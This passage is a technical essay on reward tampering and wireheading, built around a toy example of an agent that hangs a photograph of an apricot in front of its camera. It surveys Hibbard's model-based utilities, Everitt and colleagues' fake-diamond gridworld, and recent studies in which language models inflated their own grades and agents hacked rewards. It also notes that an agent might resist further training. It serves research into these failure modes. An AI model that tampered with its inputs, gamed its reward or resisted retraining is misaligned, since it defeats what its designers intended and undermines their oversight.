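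A designer could add another channel that reports whether anyone has interfered with the reward. Arbital argues that a sufficiently capable agent will eventually be able to interfere with that channel too.

The article also turns the example into a toy problem, which nobody had tried when it was written. The designers first restrict the agent to a narrow range of actions, within which the reward signal is 1 exactly when the apricot is on the plate. When they later widen the range, the agent can change parts of the environment that were previously fixed, and some of those changes produce the reward more easily than apricots do. During the restricted phase, a world with such shortcuts gives the same observations as a world without them, because no permitted action reaches the part where they differ. Success in that phase therefore can't show whether the agent values apricots or the signal.

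Yudkowsky compares two solutions. One trains the agent not to interfere with its reward, and the other gets it to identify the apricot as the cause of its readings and pursue the apricot. He would have more hope for the second than the first if someone else began interfering with the button. Training an agent only to avoid certain actions teaches it nothing about tampering that leaves its actions unchanged.

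### The example in numbers

A reduced version of the apricot problem makes the comparison exact. The agent acts once and then receives one reading from the camera, which reports either "apricot" or "blank". There is no observer and no button. The agent has two actions:

- **Place** puts a real apricot on the plate with probability 0.9. The camera is honest, so it reports "apricot" if the apricot is there and "blank" if it isn't. Place costs 0.05 units of utility.
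- **Picture** hangs a photograph of an apricot in front of the camera. The photograph stays up with probability 0.9, and the reading is then "apricot". Otherwise it slips and covers the lens, and the reading is "blank". Picture costs nothing.

After Picture, there may still be a real apricot on the plate, because somebody else may have put one there. The probability of this is $q = 0.1$, and it doesn't depend on whether the photograph stays up. (For Place, the 0.9 already includes apricots from every source.)

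Multiplying the probabilities for Picture gives $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ for a reading of "apricot" with a real apricot behind the photograph, and $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ for the same reading without one. The full table is:

| Action | Reading | Real apricot on the plate | No real apricot | Total for the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | "apricot" | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Place | "blank" | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
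| Picture | "apricot" | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Picture | "blank" | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Both actions give the reading "apricot" with probability 0.9. Unlike the reward-seeker with the loose wire, this agent can't get better readings by tampering.

A real apricot ends up on the plate with probability 0.9 after Place and 0.1 after Picture. After Place, a reading of "apricot" makes the agent certain that the apricot is real, but after Picture the probability is $0.09 / 0.90 = 0.1$, the same as before the reading. The agent can distinguish the two cases because its history includes the action it took, even though both actions give the same probabilities for the observation stream.

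The agent cannot learn the value of $q$ from its readings at all. Under Picture, the probability of the reading "apricot" is $0.9q + 0.9(1 - q)$, which is 0.9 whatever $q$ is, and $q$ has no role under Place. These are the agent's only two actions, and a policy can at most choose between them at random. The agent therefore cannot distinguish a world where $q$ is 0.1 from one where it is 0.8, and two agents who disagreed about $q$ by that much could still give the same probability to every reading under every policy.

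## How can agents that make the same predictions choose differently?

Suppose two agents face the apricot example and accept every number in its table. They agree that the reading "apricot" is equally likely after either action, and that a real apricot is much more likely after Place (0.9) than after Picture (0.1). The first agent gets 1 unit of utility if the camera reports "apricot", and the second gets 1 unit if there is an apricot on the plate. Either agent loses 0.05 units by choosing Place.

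| Utility | Place | Picture | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation: 1 if the reading is "apricot" | 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.9 | Picture |
| World state: 1 if an apricot is on the plate | 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 | 0.1 | Place |

The two agents choose opposite actions even though they forecast the same observations for each action, so no sensor reading could resolve their disagreement.

A penalty for an action makes both agents' utilities depend slightly on the history, but the penalty is the same for both, so it can't explain why they differ. It only breaks a tie for the first agent, which would be indifferent between Place and Picture if Place had no penalty. The agents disagree at any penalty between 0 and 0.8. Above 0.8, the second agent also prefers Picture.

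The second agent's choice also depends on $q$, the probability that somebody else has put an apricot on the plate. Picture is worth $q$ to this agent, so it too would hang the picture if it thought $q$ was above 0.85. The first agent would hang the picture whatever it thought $q$ was, and so would a phenomenalist with the same utility and no concept of a plate.

### A utility function that refers to a learned model

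Writing "1 if an apricot is on the plate" in a table is easier than building it into an agent that receives only camera readings and has to learn for itself what is in the room. One way to build it in is to use model-based utility functions, which Hibbard proposed as an alternative to knowledge-seeking.

The agent first spends a training period exploring, with a temporary utility function that rewards learning. It then picks the single program $q$ that best explains its history $h$ (this $q$ is a program, not the probability in the apricot example):

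$$\lambda(h) = \arg\max_{q} P(h \mid q)\, 2^{-|q|}$$

The first factor favours programs that made the history likely, and the second favours short ones. The programs can include chance, and they have internal states. If $z$ is a possible sequence of those states, the utility of a history is the average

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z)$$

The agent weights the utility of each hidden sequence by its probability, given what the agent did and saw. In the apricot example, the chance of a real apricot after the history "Picture, apricot" is 0.1, so that history's utility is $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0.1$. The history "Picture, blank" is also worth 0.1, while "Place, apricot" is worth 1 and "Place, blank" is worth 0. Averaging over the readings gives 0.1 for Picture and 0.9 for Place, before subtracting the cost.

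The agent still plans with Ring and Orseau's equations. A reward-seeker with this kind of model would still use the delusion box, and only the utility function stops this agent from using it.

Designers can't write $u_q$ in advance because they haven't seen the program that the agent will learn. In Hibbard's proposal, they instead write a specification, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy", and the agent searches its learned model for a match. If it doesn't find one, it fails or keeps searching. Designers who know the environment completely, as in chess, can program the model into the agent. Hibbard thinks that designers who know nothing about the environment can't define a model-based utility function. He expects the method to work for agents in the physical world, where designers know a fair amount.

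This kind of learning would fail in the apricot example. An agent that could only place apricots and hang pictures would find, over many trials, that it read "apricot" nine times in ten whatever it did. The shortest program that fits those readings doesn't include a plate, so the specification would match nothing. The designers would have to add the plate to the program themselves, along with the probability that somebody else had put an apricot on it.

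### Three hidden variables

In Hibbard's first worked example, the agent can't explain its readings without assuming something it doesn't see. The environment has three Boolean variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$, written here as 0 or 1. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is 1 if exactly one of the previous $r$ and $v$ was 1, and 0 otherwise. With probability 0.01 this last rule fails, and $s$ takes the opposite value.

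The agent's two sensors show $s$ and $v$, but nothing shows $r$. As long as the rule doesn't fail and the variables aren't all 0, the environment repeats a cycle of seven steps:

| Step | $s$ | $r$ (hidden) | $v$ | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 |

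The agent sets four binary action variables at each step. One of them, $a$, is a guess about $r$. The other three, $b$, $c$ and $d$, make up a delusion box. If the agent sets $b$ to 1, its readings become the values it chose for $c$ and $d$. None of the actions affects $s$, $r$ or $v$. The utility is 1 when $a$ equals the environment variable that the sensors don't show, and 0 otherwise.

The agent has two reasons to include a hidden variable in its model. First, two binary variables have only four combinations, too few to track a cycle of seven. In the table, steps 1 and 4 give the same readings, but different readings follow them. Second, if the agent overwrites its readings for a few steps and then stops, they usually resume at the point the cycle would have reached, so something other than the readings must have tracked the cycle. Hibbard used a program to test 1,458 simple candidates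 and found that only the true rules fitted. He calls it "very likely" that the agent will learn them, though the random failures might happen to coincide with one of the agent's actions and mislead it.

Once the agent has the right model, it has to keep guessing $r$. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* puts its accuracy at 0.99 if it watches the environment and 0.5 if it overwrites its readings. By Hibbard's equations, though, an agent that watches can be right every time, because the new $r$ is an exact copy of the previous $s$, which the agent has just seen.

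The agent loses this advantage gradually while it can't see $s$. After one overwritten step, it has to predict $s$, so its next guess about $r$ is right with probability 0.99. That probability drops to about 0.96 after seven overwritten steps and about 0.72 after seventy. In the long run it falls to 0.5, because every failure that the agent misses can put it out of phase with the cycle.

Overwriting has no benefit to offset this loss, because the utility doesn't depend on the readings. The agent therefore leaves $b$ at 0, which is Hibbard's Proposition 3. His general explanation is that an agent with a model-based utility needs accurate estimates of the world, so it needs to keep observing it.

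That reason doesn't apply in every case. Hibbard's agent can't influence $r$, so its sensors matter only for the information they provide. In the apricot example, the agent acts once and gets its reading too late to use it. The second agent rejects Picture because a picture doesn't put an apricot on the plate. It doesn't care about having a clear view, so it wouldn't object to placing the apricot and then hanging the photograph if it could do both without giving anything up.

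Hibbard acknowledges a related limit. If the rule for $s$ never failed, the agent could learn the cycle, find its place in it, and predict $r$ forever, so honest observation would have no further value. Hibbard answers in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that our universe is fundamentally stochastic, so no agent can learn to predict it perfectly. But a designer cares about particular variables, some of which are very predictable. If the rule failed once in a million steps, one blind step would lower the expected utility of the next guess by only a millionth, and almost any small benefit from overwriting the readings would outweigh that loss.

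In his second example, the sensor does show the variable $s$, which takes a new random value every four steps and keeps it in between. The agent gets 1 unit if its guess at one step matches $s$ at the next. If it watches the sensor, it is right on three steps in four and on half of the rest, for an average of 0.875. If it permanently overwrites its readings, it averages 0.5.

Suppose we change the utility so that the guess has to match the next reading instead of the next $s$. The agent can now set the reading equal to its guess and score 1 every time. Its model of the environment and its forecasts for every action are unchanged, but it now prefers to overwrite its readings.

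Hibbard acknowledges that he argues from examples and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid self-delusion. His agents also need an accurate model. In a 2013 note, he says that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while drying its hair.

### Fake diamonds

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for more general conditions. They consider an agent whose reward comes from an implemented reward function, typically a computer program that turns sensor data into a number. The agent might rewrite the program. It might instead feed the program false data, which they call input tampering. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug that makes its GPS receiver report that it has arrived, and then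 stop driving.

The relation between sensors and the world also changes for innocent reasons, such as a robot turning its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore count a change as tampering only if the readings no longer relate to the task-relevant facts in any way the designers intended. Putting a picture in front of a camera qualifies, even though the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it.

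Their example is a gridworld, a board of squares on which the agent can push rocks and diamonds and must bring diamonds to a goal area. The agent sees only four squares, those above and to the right of it, and the reward function receives the same observations. The reward depends on how many diamonds appeared in the most recent view of the goal area.

Two special squares let the agent tamper with its four-square view. Each visit to one adds a fake diamond to part of the view, and each visit to the other adds a fake rock. The fakes move with the agent, and Everitt and colleagues compare them to little pictures taped to the camera lens. If the agent tries to add a fifth fake, they all disappear. The board has one real diamond, so the agent gets the most reward by covering its whole view with fakes and then walking to the goal area.

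One remedy is to give the reward function the whole history. Since the history includes the agent's moves, the function can tell whether the agent visited the fake-diamond square. Everitt and colleagues observe that a suitable function exists whenever some deterministic policy reliably does the task, because the function can pay the agent only while it follows that policy. On their board, the agent would have to step up, then go right, then stop. They concede that this is impractical, since a designer who knew the policy could simply program it in. (Whether a history utility can always stand in for a world-state utility is a further question.)

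The other remedy, which they take from Hibbard, is to base the reward on the agent's belief state, the summary of its history that it uses to predict future readings. Suppose the agent has just taped a fake diamond over its view of an empty square. The fake can come off, so to predict its later views well, the agent has to remember that the square is empty and where the real diamond is. An agent trained only to predict its readings can therefore learn a belief state that tracks the real diamond. The reward can then depend only on that diamond, so that adding fakes no longer increases it.

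This remedy works only if the history contains enough information to show whether the agent has done the task, and the belief state records that information. An agent that learns only to predict readings has no reason to keep track of something that no future reading could reveal. The apricot example violates the second condition because no later reading depends on the plate.

The reward function also has to match the way the agent's predictive model represents beliefs. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that is 90% confident that the world is in state 1. One predictive model might represent this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first model would encourage the opposite behaviour if the agent switched to the second.

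An agent might therefore try to influence its own predictive model. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent has no reason to do this if it plans as though it will use its present model to choose all its future actions. Their proof assumes a fixed reward function and a private model, meaning one that affects the world only through the agent's actions. An agent that accounts for future changes to its model may want to prevent them, which could mean resisting further training.

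These results come from causal diagrams. An agent can have a reason to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that variable, to its reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the agent has that reason. The analysis also assumes discrete time steps, clearly defined actions and observations, and a single fixed task.

As with the delusion box, an agent loses information by tampering with its camera if its reward is computed from the same camera. If the reward came from a separate camera, the agent could tamper with that one without losing information, so its incentive to tamper would be stronger.

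### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Everitt and colleagues called for experiments to check that their designs work in practice. Recent experiments have mostly tested the incentive to tamper and provide less evidence about the remedies.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) first prove a result about observation-based rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose one action tampers with the reading and always gives the maximum reward, while no honest action gives more than $r_{\text{task}}$ on average, which is below 1. If the tampering action is always available, taking it now earns the agent at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$ more on average than taking any honest action first. The apricot example doesn't meet these conditions, because the photograph can slip.

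They then trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic, summarise news articles and grade their own answers. When a model's grade was its reward, the reward for summaries rose to about 0.95 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. The models' grades for summaries exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92, compared with about 0.55 when the grade had no effect on the reward. More than half of the inflation was therefore ordinary overconfidence, and the incentive accounted for the remaining 0.37 or so.

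Africa and Ting acknowledge that they tested only two fairly small models and one simple kind of tampering. A model that writes its own grade also chooses its reading directly, so the experiment can't show whether a reward based on beliefs about the world would have helped.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that an agent can plan with beliefs about hidden states, or with its full history, and still gain by rewiring its reward if it maximises the reward it receives. The proof concerns the reward channel, not the sensors, but the first apricot agent has the same problem. Its accurate belief about the plate doesn't affect its choice because its utility doesn't use that belief.

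An analysis of incentives, such as Everitt and colleagues', identifies what an agent has reason to do, but a learning algorithm can settle on something worse. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, received a signal that their needs were satisfied. They could trigger this signal themselves, but a cap limited how much they could gain from it. Solving the task was the optimal policy at every setting the researchers checked, yet in both tasks the agents relieved their needs and ended the episode without solving the task. A modest penalty for resetting the signal led agents to solve the task again.

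Inferring an agent's values from its good behaviour is also risky. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested language models on text versions of a set of safety gridworlds. The models got high observed reward but did poorly on the hidden objectives, and training them on the reward widened the gap. Some behaviour that looked safe came from misunderstanding the environment. Similarly, a model that leaves a fake diamond alone may want the real one, or it may not have realised that the fake would fool the sensor.

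Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) come closer to testing a remedy in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Before their agent learns from a new experience, it forecasts how its training would go with and without that experience. It scores both forecasts by its current estimate of value and rejects the experience if learning from it would lower the score. They report that this reduces reward hacking in diverse environments while the agent continues to improve at the intended task. The method protects the agent's current values, so its success depends on what those values are. If an agent already valued the camera reading most, the same check would help preserve that value.

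Other work defines an agent's standard in terms of the world. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, trains a network in a small simulated world where people ask for water. Harm is measured by whether a person gets clean water in time, not by any report that they did. But a witness, either another network or a sensor, still has to make the person's state observable, and Balogh includes trials with a falsified witness among those that mark the method's limits. This standard removes the reward for a false report, but a false report can still mislead the agent.

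A direct trial of belief-based rewards, in which an agent trained on them could reach for the fake diamonds, still seems to be missing.

### Whether the agent with the picture is making a mistake

The agent that hangs the picture hasn't fooled itself, since the reading doesn't make it any more confident that there is a real apricot. It would accept the same bets about the plate as the agent that chose Place. It wanted a certain reading, and hanging the picture produces that reading as reliably as Place does while scoring 0.05 higher by the agent's own standard.

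"Delusion" therefore describes what this agent does from an outsider's point of view. So does "tampering", at least as Everitt and colleagues define it, because the designers' intentions determine the range over which a sensor is supposed to vary. Hibbard is open about wanting agents to observe the world accurately for their builders' sake, "so that they pursue our intentions in building them".

People sometimes value appearances too. Everitt and colleagues list virtual reality as a real example of input tampering, since people build headsets partly to make their circumstances seem more interesting than they are. Someone who uses a headset to see a mountain doesn't usually believe the mountain is there.

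The designers surely meant the apricot. They put the reading in the utility function because it was available and usually coincided with an apricot. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* treats a utility function computed from a learned model as an approximation to an ideal one that fully expresses the designers' intention. By that standard, a utility function that counts only camera readings is a poor approximation.

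But this shows that the designers made a mistake, not that the agent did. The agent could be 99% sure that they wanted an apricot, correctly predict that they will be annoyed, and still hang the picture, because its utility doesn't depend on what they wanted.

A more ambitious reply is that the agent itself would prefer the apricot if it reflected. Hibbard uses himself as an example, writing that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he can foresee that addiction would stop him caring about his health and his wife, and he cares about them now. His motives depend on his model of the world, so he rejects a future in which he would feel satisfied while the things he values declined.

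This works for Hibbard because he already values his health and his wife. An agent that values only its readings would consider only how apricots affect those readings, and would find that they cost 0.05 more than a photograph. Hibbard proves that an agent won't change its utility function if it makes only changes that are strict improvements by its current one. The proof assumes a constant discount rate and an environment that can't read or alter the agent's program. He notes that the result isn't limited to model-based utilities, so it applies to the first agent's preference for readings as well as the second agent's preference for apricots.

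An agent that treats its readings as evidence of something else it values could change its choice after reflection. Everitt and colleagues describe a related design they call direct learning. The agent tries to maximise an intended reward function that it can't observe, and it treats what its users tell it as data about that function. It doesn't update on sources it knows are untrustworthy. Such an agent could look back at a day spent collecting misleading approval and conclude that, by its own standard, it had made a mistake.

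The drawback of this design is that the agent can't learn from experience how the data relate to the intended reward, because it never observes that reward. The designers have to specify the relation, and if they get it wrong, the agent may ignore a correction it should have accepted. The agent that hangs the picture needs no such relation, because its goal is the reading itself.

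## Can a value placed on the world be rewritten as a value placed on histories?

On Everitt and colleagues' small board, a reward that depends on the whole history can keep an agent away from the fake diamonds, but the designers have to know the right route before they can write that reward. A more useful result would show whether every utility function over world states has a counterpart over histories that leads to the same choices. If so, a phenomenalist with no concept of an apricot or a plate could act exactly like an agent that cares about apricots.

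A value placed on the world can be rewritten as a value placed on histories, at least for agents with a finite lifetime and a bounded utility function. The proof came out of an exchange in 2012 and 2013 between two people trying to give AIXI a goal other than reward.

### Two ways to give AIXI a goal

Anja Heinisch, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, proposed replacing AIXI's reward channel with a utility function over whole histories of actions and observations. If a person rewards the agent by pressing a button, the agent has a reason to threaten or deceive that person, or to replace them with someone more compliant.

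Alex Mennen thought this helped only a little. A utility function over histories can penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent will exploit any gap in the penalties. In December 2012 he proposed instead making utility a function of the program that the world runs on and the agent's actions, because together they determine everything that happens.

AIXI's formula doesn't leave an obvious place for such a function, because the rewards stand outside the sum over programs. However, every program in that sum prints the same rewards, so the total reward can move inside the sum without changing the result. A function of the program can then replace it:

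$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \; \sum_{q:\,q(a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 \ldots o_m} u(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

If one of the programs simulates a room with a lamp, $u$ can depend on whether the simulated lamp is lit.

Hay (2005), in *Optimal Agents*, had described a similar agent seven years earlier. It wants some variable in the environment to take certain values, and it scores each complete history $h$ by

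$$E[U \mid h] = \sum_{e} U(e)\, P(e \mid h)$$

where $e$ ranges over the possible values of the variable. One of Hay's examples is set in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by fixed rules. The agent observes one region of the board and controls another, and its utility is the number of gliders, a kind of moving pattern, on the whole board. Most of those gliders may never enter the region it observes. Yet $E[U \mid h]$ depends only on the history, so the agent's score for each history is already a history utility.

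### Proof that the two are equivalent

Heinisch proved that Mennen's kind of utility function and her own have the same expressive power. One direction is easy, because a utility function over histories can be used unchanged in every environment.

For the other direction, let $w(\nu)$ be the prior weight of environment $\nu$, and let $\nu(h)$ be the probability that $\nu$ produces the observations in $h$ when the agent takes the actions in $h$. Let $u_\nu(h)$ be the utility of $h$ if $\nu$ is the true environment. The agent's overall probability for the observations is the mixture $\xi(h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(h)$. The history utility is then

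$$u(h) = \frac{\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(h)\,u_\nu(h)}{\xi(h)}$$

By Bayes' rule, $w(\nu)\,\nu(h)/\xi(h)$ is the probability of $\nu$ after the history $h$, a quantity that *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) also uses. So $u(h)$ is an average of the environment-specific utilities, weighted by how probable each environment is once $h$ has happened. (Hibbard averages over the hidden states of one program in the same way.)

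To see that this function gives the same choices, consider any policy $\pi$, and write $\pi(h)$ for the product of the probabilities with which it chooses the actions in $h$. The probability of $h$ in environment $\nu$ is $\pi(h)\,\nu(h)$. The expected utility of $\pi$ for Mennen's agent is therefore

$$\sum_\nu w(\nu) \sum_h \pi(h)\,\nu(h)\,u_\nu(h) = \sum_h \pi(h) \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(h)\,u_\nu(h) = \sum_h \pi(h)\,\xi(h)\,u(h)$$

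The first step changes the order of the sums, which is valid if the utilities are bounded. The second uses the definition of $u(h)$. If $\xi(h)$ is zero, the history has no chance of happening and $u(h)$ can take any value. The last expression is the expected utility of $\pi$ for an agent that uses $u$. The two agents therefore give every policy the same value, so they rank all policies the same way.

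Heinisch's first sketch of the formula added up the utilities of all the programs that fit the history, and Mennen pointed out that she had left out the weights $2^{-\ell(q)}$. Suppose only two programs fit, one of 10 bits with utility 0 and one of 13 bits with utility 1. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the history is worth 1/9. If the utilities are swapped, the history is worth 8/9, but the unweighted sum is still 1.

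### The apricot example as a history utility

The apricot example doesn't mention programs, but we can treat each way things might turn out as a separate environment. After Picture, there are four:

| Environment | Prior weight | Reading after Picture | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph stays up, real apricot on the plate | 0.09 | "apricot" | 1 |
| Photograph stays up, no real apricot | 0.81 | "apricot" | 0 |
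| Photograph slips, real apricot on the plate | 0.01 | "blank" | 1 |
| Photograph slips, no real apricot | 0.09 | "blank" | 0 |

The history "Picture, apricot" is consistent with only the first two environments, so its utility is $(0.09 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 0)/0.90 = 0.1$. It had the same value under a model-based utility function. The values of the other three histories also match: 0.1 for "Picture, blank", 1 for "Place, apricot" and 0 for "Place, blank".

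An agent with these four numbers therefore chooses Place, like the agent that values the apricot itself.

A cruder history utility, such as one that gives 1 to any history containing Place and 0 to the rest, could produce the same choice. But an agent using it would keep choosing Place until the cost reached 1, whereas the agent that values apricots switches to Picture at a cost of 0.8. The posterior average reproduces both the choice and the 0.8 threshold.

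Once somebody has worked out the four numbers, an agent that uses them doesn't need any belief about the plate. It can hold the phenomenalist hypothesis that "apricot" follows either action with probability 0.9, and still choose Place. This supports part of the valuation-only claim. If a physicalist and a phenomenalist forecast the same readings but choose differently, some change to the phenomenalist's utility function would remove the difference. It also means that nobody can tell from an agent's choices whether it has any concept of a plate.

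### Why a utility over readings isn't enough

The history utility works because it can give different values to "Place, apricot" and "Picture, apricot". An observation utility can't do this. Let $f$ be any function of the reading. Then

$$\text{Place: } 0.9 f(\text{apricot}) + 0.1 f(\text{blank}) - 0.05$$

$$\text{Picture: } 0.9 f(\text{apricot}) + 0.1 f(\text{blank})$$

Picture is better by exactly 0.05, whatever $f$ is. Making a reading of "apricot" worth a thousand units instead of one adds the same amount to both lines, so the difference stays the same.

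The same argument applies whenever two policies give every observation stream the same probability, even if the agent doesn't maximize expected utility. A cautious agent might rank policies by their worst likely stream of readings, but as long as its ranking depends only on each stream's probability, the two policies will tie and the agent will choose the one that uses fewer resources.

The argument needs the probabilities to match, or at least be close. Suppose the photograph stayed up only 80% of the time. An agent that gets 1 unit for reading "apricot" would value Picture at 0.8 and Place at 0.85, so it would put a real apricot on the plate. Its designers might conclude that it valued apricots. If someone gave it better tape, so that the photograph stayed up 95% of the time, it would hang the photograph instead.

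### Heinisch's delusion-box lemma

Heinisch also argued that an agent with a well-specified utility function will not choose to build a delusion box. In her proof, one action builds the box in some environments and does something legitimate in the others, and the agent can take it only at the last step. She assumes that the designers have identified every environment where the action builds a box and assigned the result no value there. The agent will then take the action only if its benefits in the other environments justify it.

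The proof shows only that the agent won't build a delusion box for its own sake, which is a weaker conclusion than the lemma's wording suggests. Suppose an unfamiliar lever has a 30% chance of switching on a delusion box, which is worth 0, and a 70% chance of honestly achieving something worth 0.9. Pulling the lever has an expected value of 0.63. If the best alternative is worth 0.5, the agent will pull the lever despite the 30% chance of ending up with a box.

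The premise also demands a lot of the designers, who would have to go through infinitely many programs and recognise the fakes. Heinisch herself gives an example of how they could fail, in which they write down high values for the actions that lead to rescuing a princess and don't foresee that the agent is much more likely to rescue one in a video game.

Heinisch thought that Mennen's type of utility function did not solve this problem, because someone still has to specify which combinations of action and environment contain a box. Mennen replied that AIXI could solve it fairly easily. Some programs imitate another program's output while working quite differently inside, and AIXI considers both the imitation and the original.

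In the apricot example, Mennen seems to be right. Nobody had to label the photograph as a fake. Picture scores badly because the plate is usually empty, and the same utility function would give the right score to a hologram or a painted camera lens. But this works only because the example specifies what is on the plate. A designer given an arbitrary program has to find the part that represents the plate, if it has one, and neither Heinisch nor Mennen offered a way to do that.

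A commenter on the exchange pointed out a further difficulty that would remain even with a perfect method of finding plates. If the real world is at least as complicated as the agent, the agent may have no program that describes it fully. Programs will keep their weight by predicting readings well, and there is no reason to expect their errors about everything else to be small.

### Agents without a last step

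The proof of equivalence assumed a finite lifetime and bounded utilities. Without the bound, the sum over programs can diverge even for a single finite history. Infinitely many programs may fit that history, and if $u(q)$ were $2^{\ell(q)}$, each of them would add $2^{\ell(q)} \times 2^{-\ell(q)} = 1$ to the sum. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) proves a related result for utilities over endless streams of perceptions. Under its assumptions, one of which may be "not-so-plausible" by the paper's own account, an unbounded utility function leaves the expected utility of every policy undefined.

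Even with a bounded utility function, an agent that never stops can have no optimal policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which the agent receives $1 - 1/t$ if it first takes a certain action at step $t$, and nothing if it never does. Acting at step 10 gives 0.9, and acting at step 11 gives about 0.91. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so no policy is optimal. Mennen used almost the same example in 2012. He suggested, among other options, accepting a policy that comes within some tiny amount of the best achievable value.

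Wyeth and Hutter define AIXI for history utilities in general, with or without rewards, and prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous. Continuity means, roughly, that if two histories agree for long enough, their utilities must be close. Suppose a real apricot on the plate at step $t$ is worth $2^{-t}$. Everything after step 10 is then worth less than a thousandth in total, so if two histories agree about the apricot for the first ten steps, their utilities differ by less than a thousandth. The utility in the $1 - 1/t$ example isn't continuous, because a history of endless waiting agrees for a million steps with a history whose utility is almost 1.

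A continuous utility over world states can become discontinuous when it is rewritten as a utility over histories. The weather reporter's wind gauge, for example, may have jammed at "no wind", and its utility could be 1 if the gauge works and 0 if it has jammed. This utility is constant within either environment, and therefore continuous. Rewritten over histories, it becomes the probability that the gauge works, given the readings. An endless run of "no wind" has utility 0, because the probability of a jam approaches 1. But a run that matches it for a million readings and then shows wind has utility 1, since a jammed gauge can't show wind. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem doesn't apply directly to this function, although an optimal policy may still exist.

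They also have to decide how to treat hypotheses that stop predicting after a finite number of steps. The usual interpretation is that the agent may have died. In their example, one action gives a reward of 1 every time. The other gives a reward of 2, but each use has a 50% chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. Always taking the safe action is therefore worth 1 in total, while always taking the risky one is worth $2 \times (1/4 + 1/16 + \cdots) = 2/3$.

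Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the end of the predictions could instead represent ignorance about what comes next. A pessimistic agent would then assume the worst possible rewards. The smallest possible reward in this example is 1, so the agent assumes a reward of 1 at every step after the predictions end. This raises the value of the risky action by $2/3$ to $4/3$, so the agent now prefers it to the safe one.

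An agent that cares about the world faces a similar question, because apricots can stay on plates after its last reading. Wyeth and Hutter's most general version allows for this by giving utilities to histories that end as well as those that don't. A designer could set those utilities using the posterior average, counting what each environment contains after the readings stop.

### What the rewriting costs

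The history utility is harder to compute than the utilities it combines. A computer can approximate the mixture $\xi(h)$ from below by running every program in parallel and adding each program's weight to a running total once it prints the right observations. The total never falls, so it is always a lower bound on $\xi(h)$. The numerator of $u(h)$ can be approximated in the same way if the environment-specific utilities are computable and not negative.

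Dividing one total by the other loses the guarantee. Suppose the computer first finds the 13-bit program with utility 1, and so estimates $u(h)$ as 1. When it finds the 10-bit program with utility 0, the estimate drops to 1/9, and a later discovery could raise it again. The estimates converge to the right answer, but the computer generally cannot tell how close the current one is. Conditional probabilities under Solomonoff's prior have the same problem. Leike and Hutter (2017) show that a computer can enumerate the prior from below but can only approximate the conditional probabilities.

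Heinisch tentatively preferred the environment-specific form for this reason. The problem is partly avoidable, though, because an agent needs only the product $\xi(h)\,u(h)$ to plan, and that product is the numerator. The division is necessary only if somebody wants the history utility as a separate function.

The rewriting also discards information that a designer can't recover. AIXI's mixture can be a sum over programs or over probability measures on readings. Heinisch thought the two were much the same, which is true for forecasting readings. Mennen objected that a program has an internal state at every step, so an agent can care about what happens on a part of the machine's tape that never affects its readings. A measure that only gives probabilities for readings has no such state. In the apricot example, such a measure would give "apricot" a probability of 0.9 after either action, and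 nobody could work out from this that the two Picture histories should be worth 0.1. The designer has to calculate the history utility from a model that still includes the plate.

The biggest drawback is that the history utility has the prior built into it. The value of 0.1 for the Picture histories is $q$, the probability that somebody else put an apricot on the plate. Suppose the designers learn that a fruit seller restocks the plate on most days, and $q$ should have been 0.9. An agent with the original world-state utility and the corrected prior would hang the picture, which is worth 0.9 to it, compared with 0.85 for Place. An agent with the old history utility would keep paying for apricots that it usually didn't need to supply. The designers would have to recalculate its utility function.

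A new utility function is needed only when the prior changes. Ordinary learning from readings doesn't require one, because the formula already gives a value for every history the agent might have.

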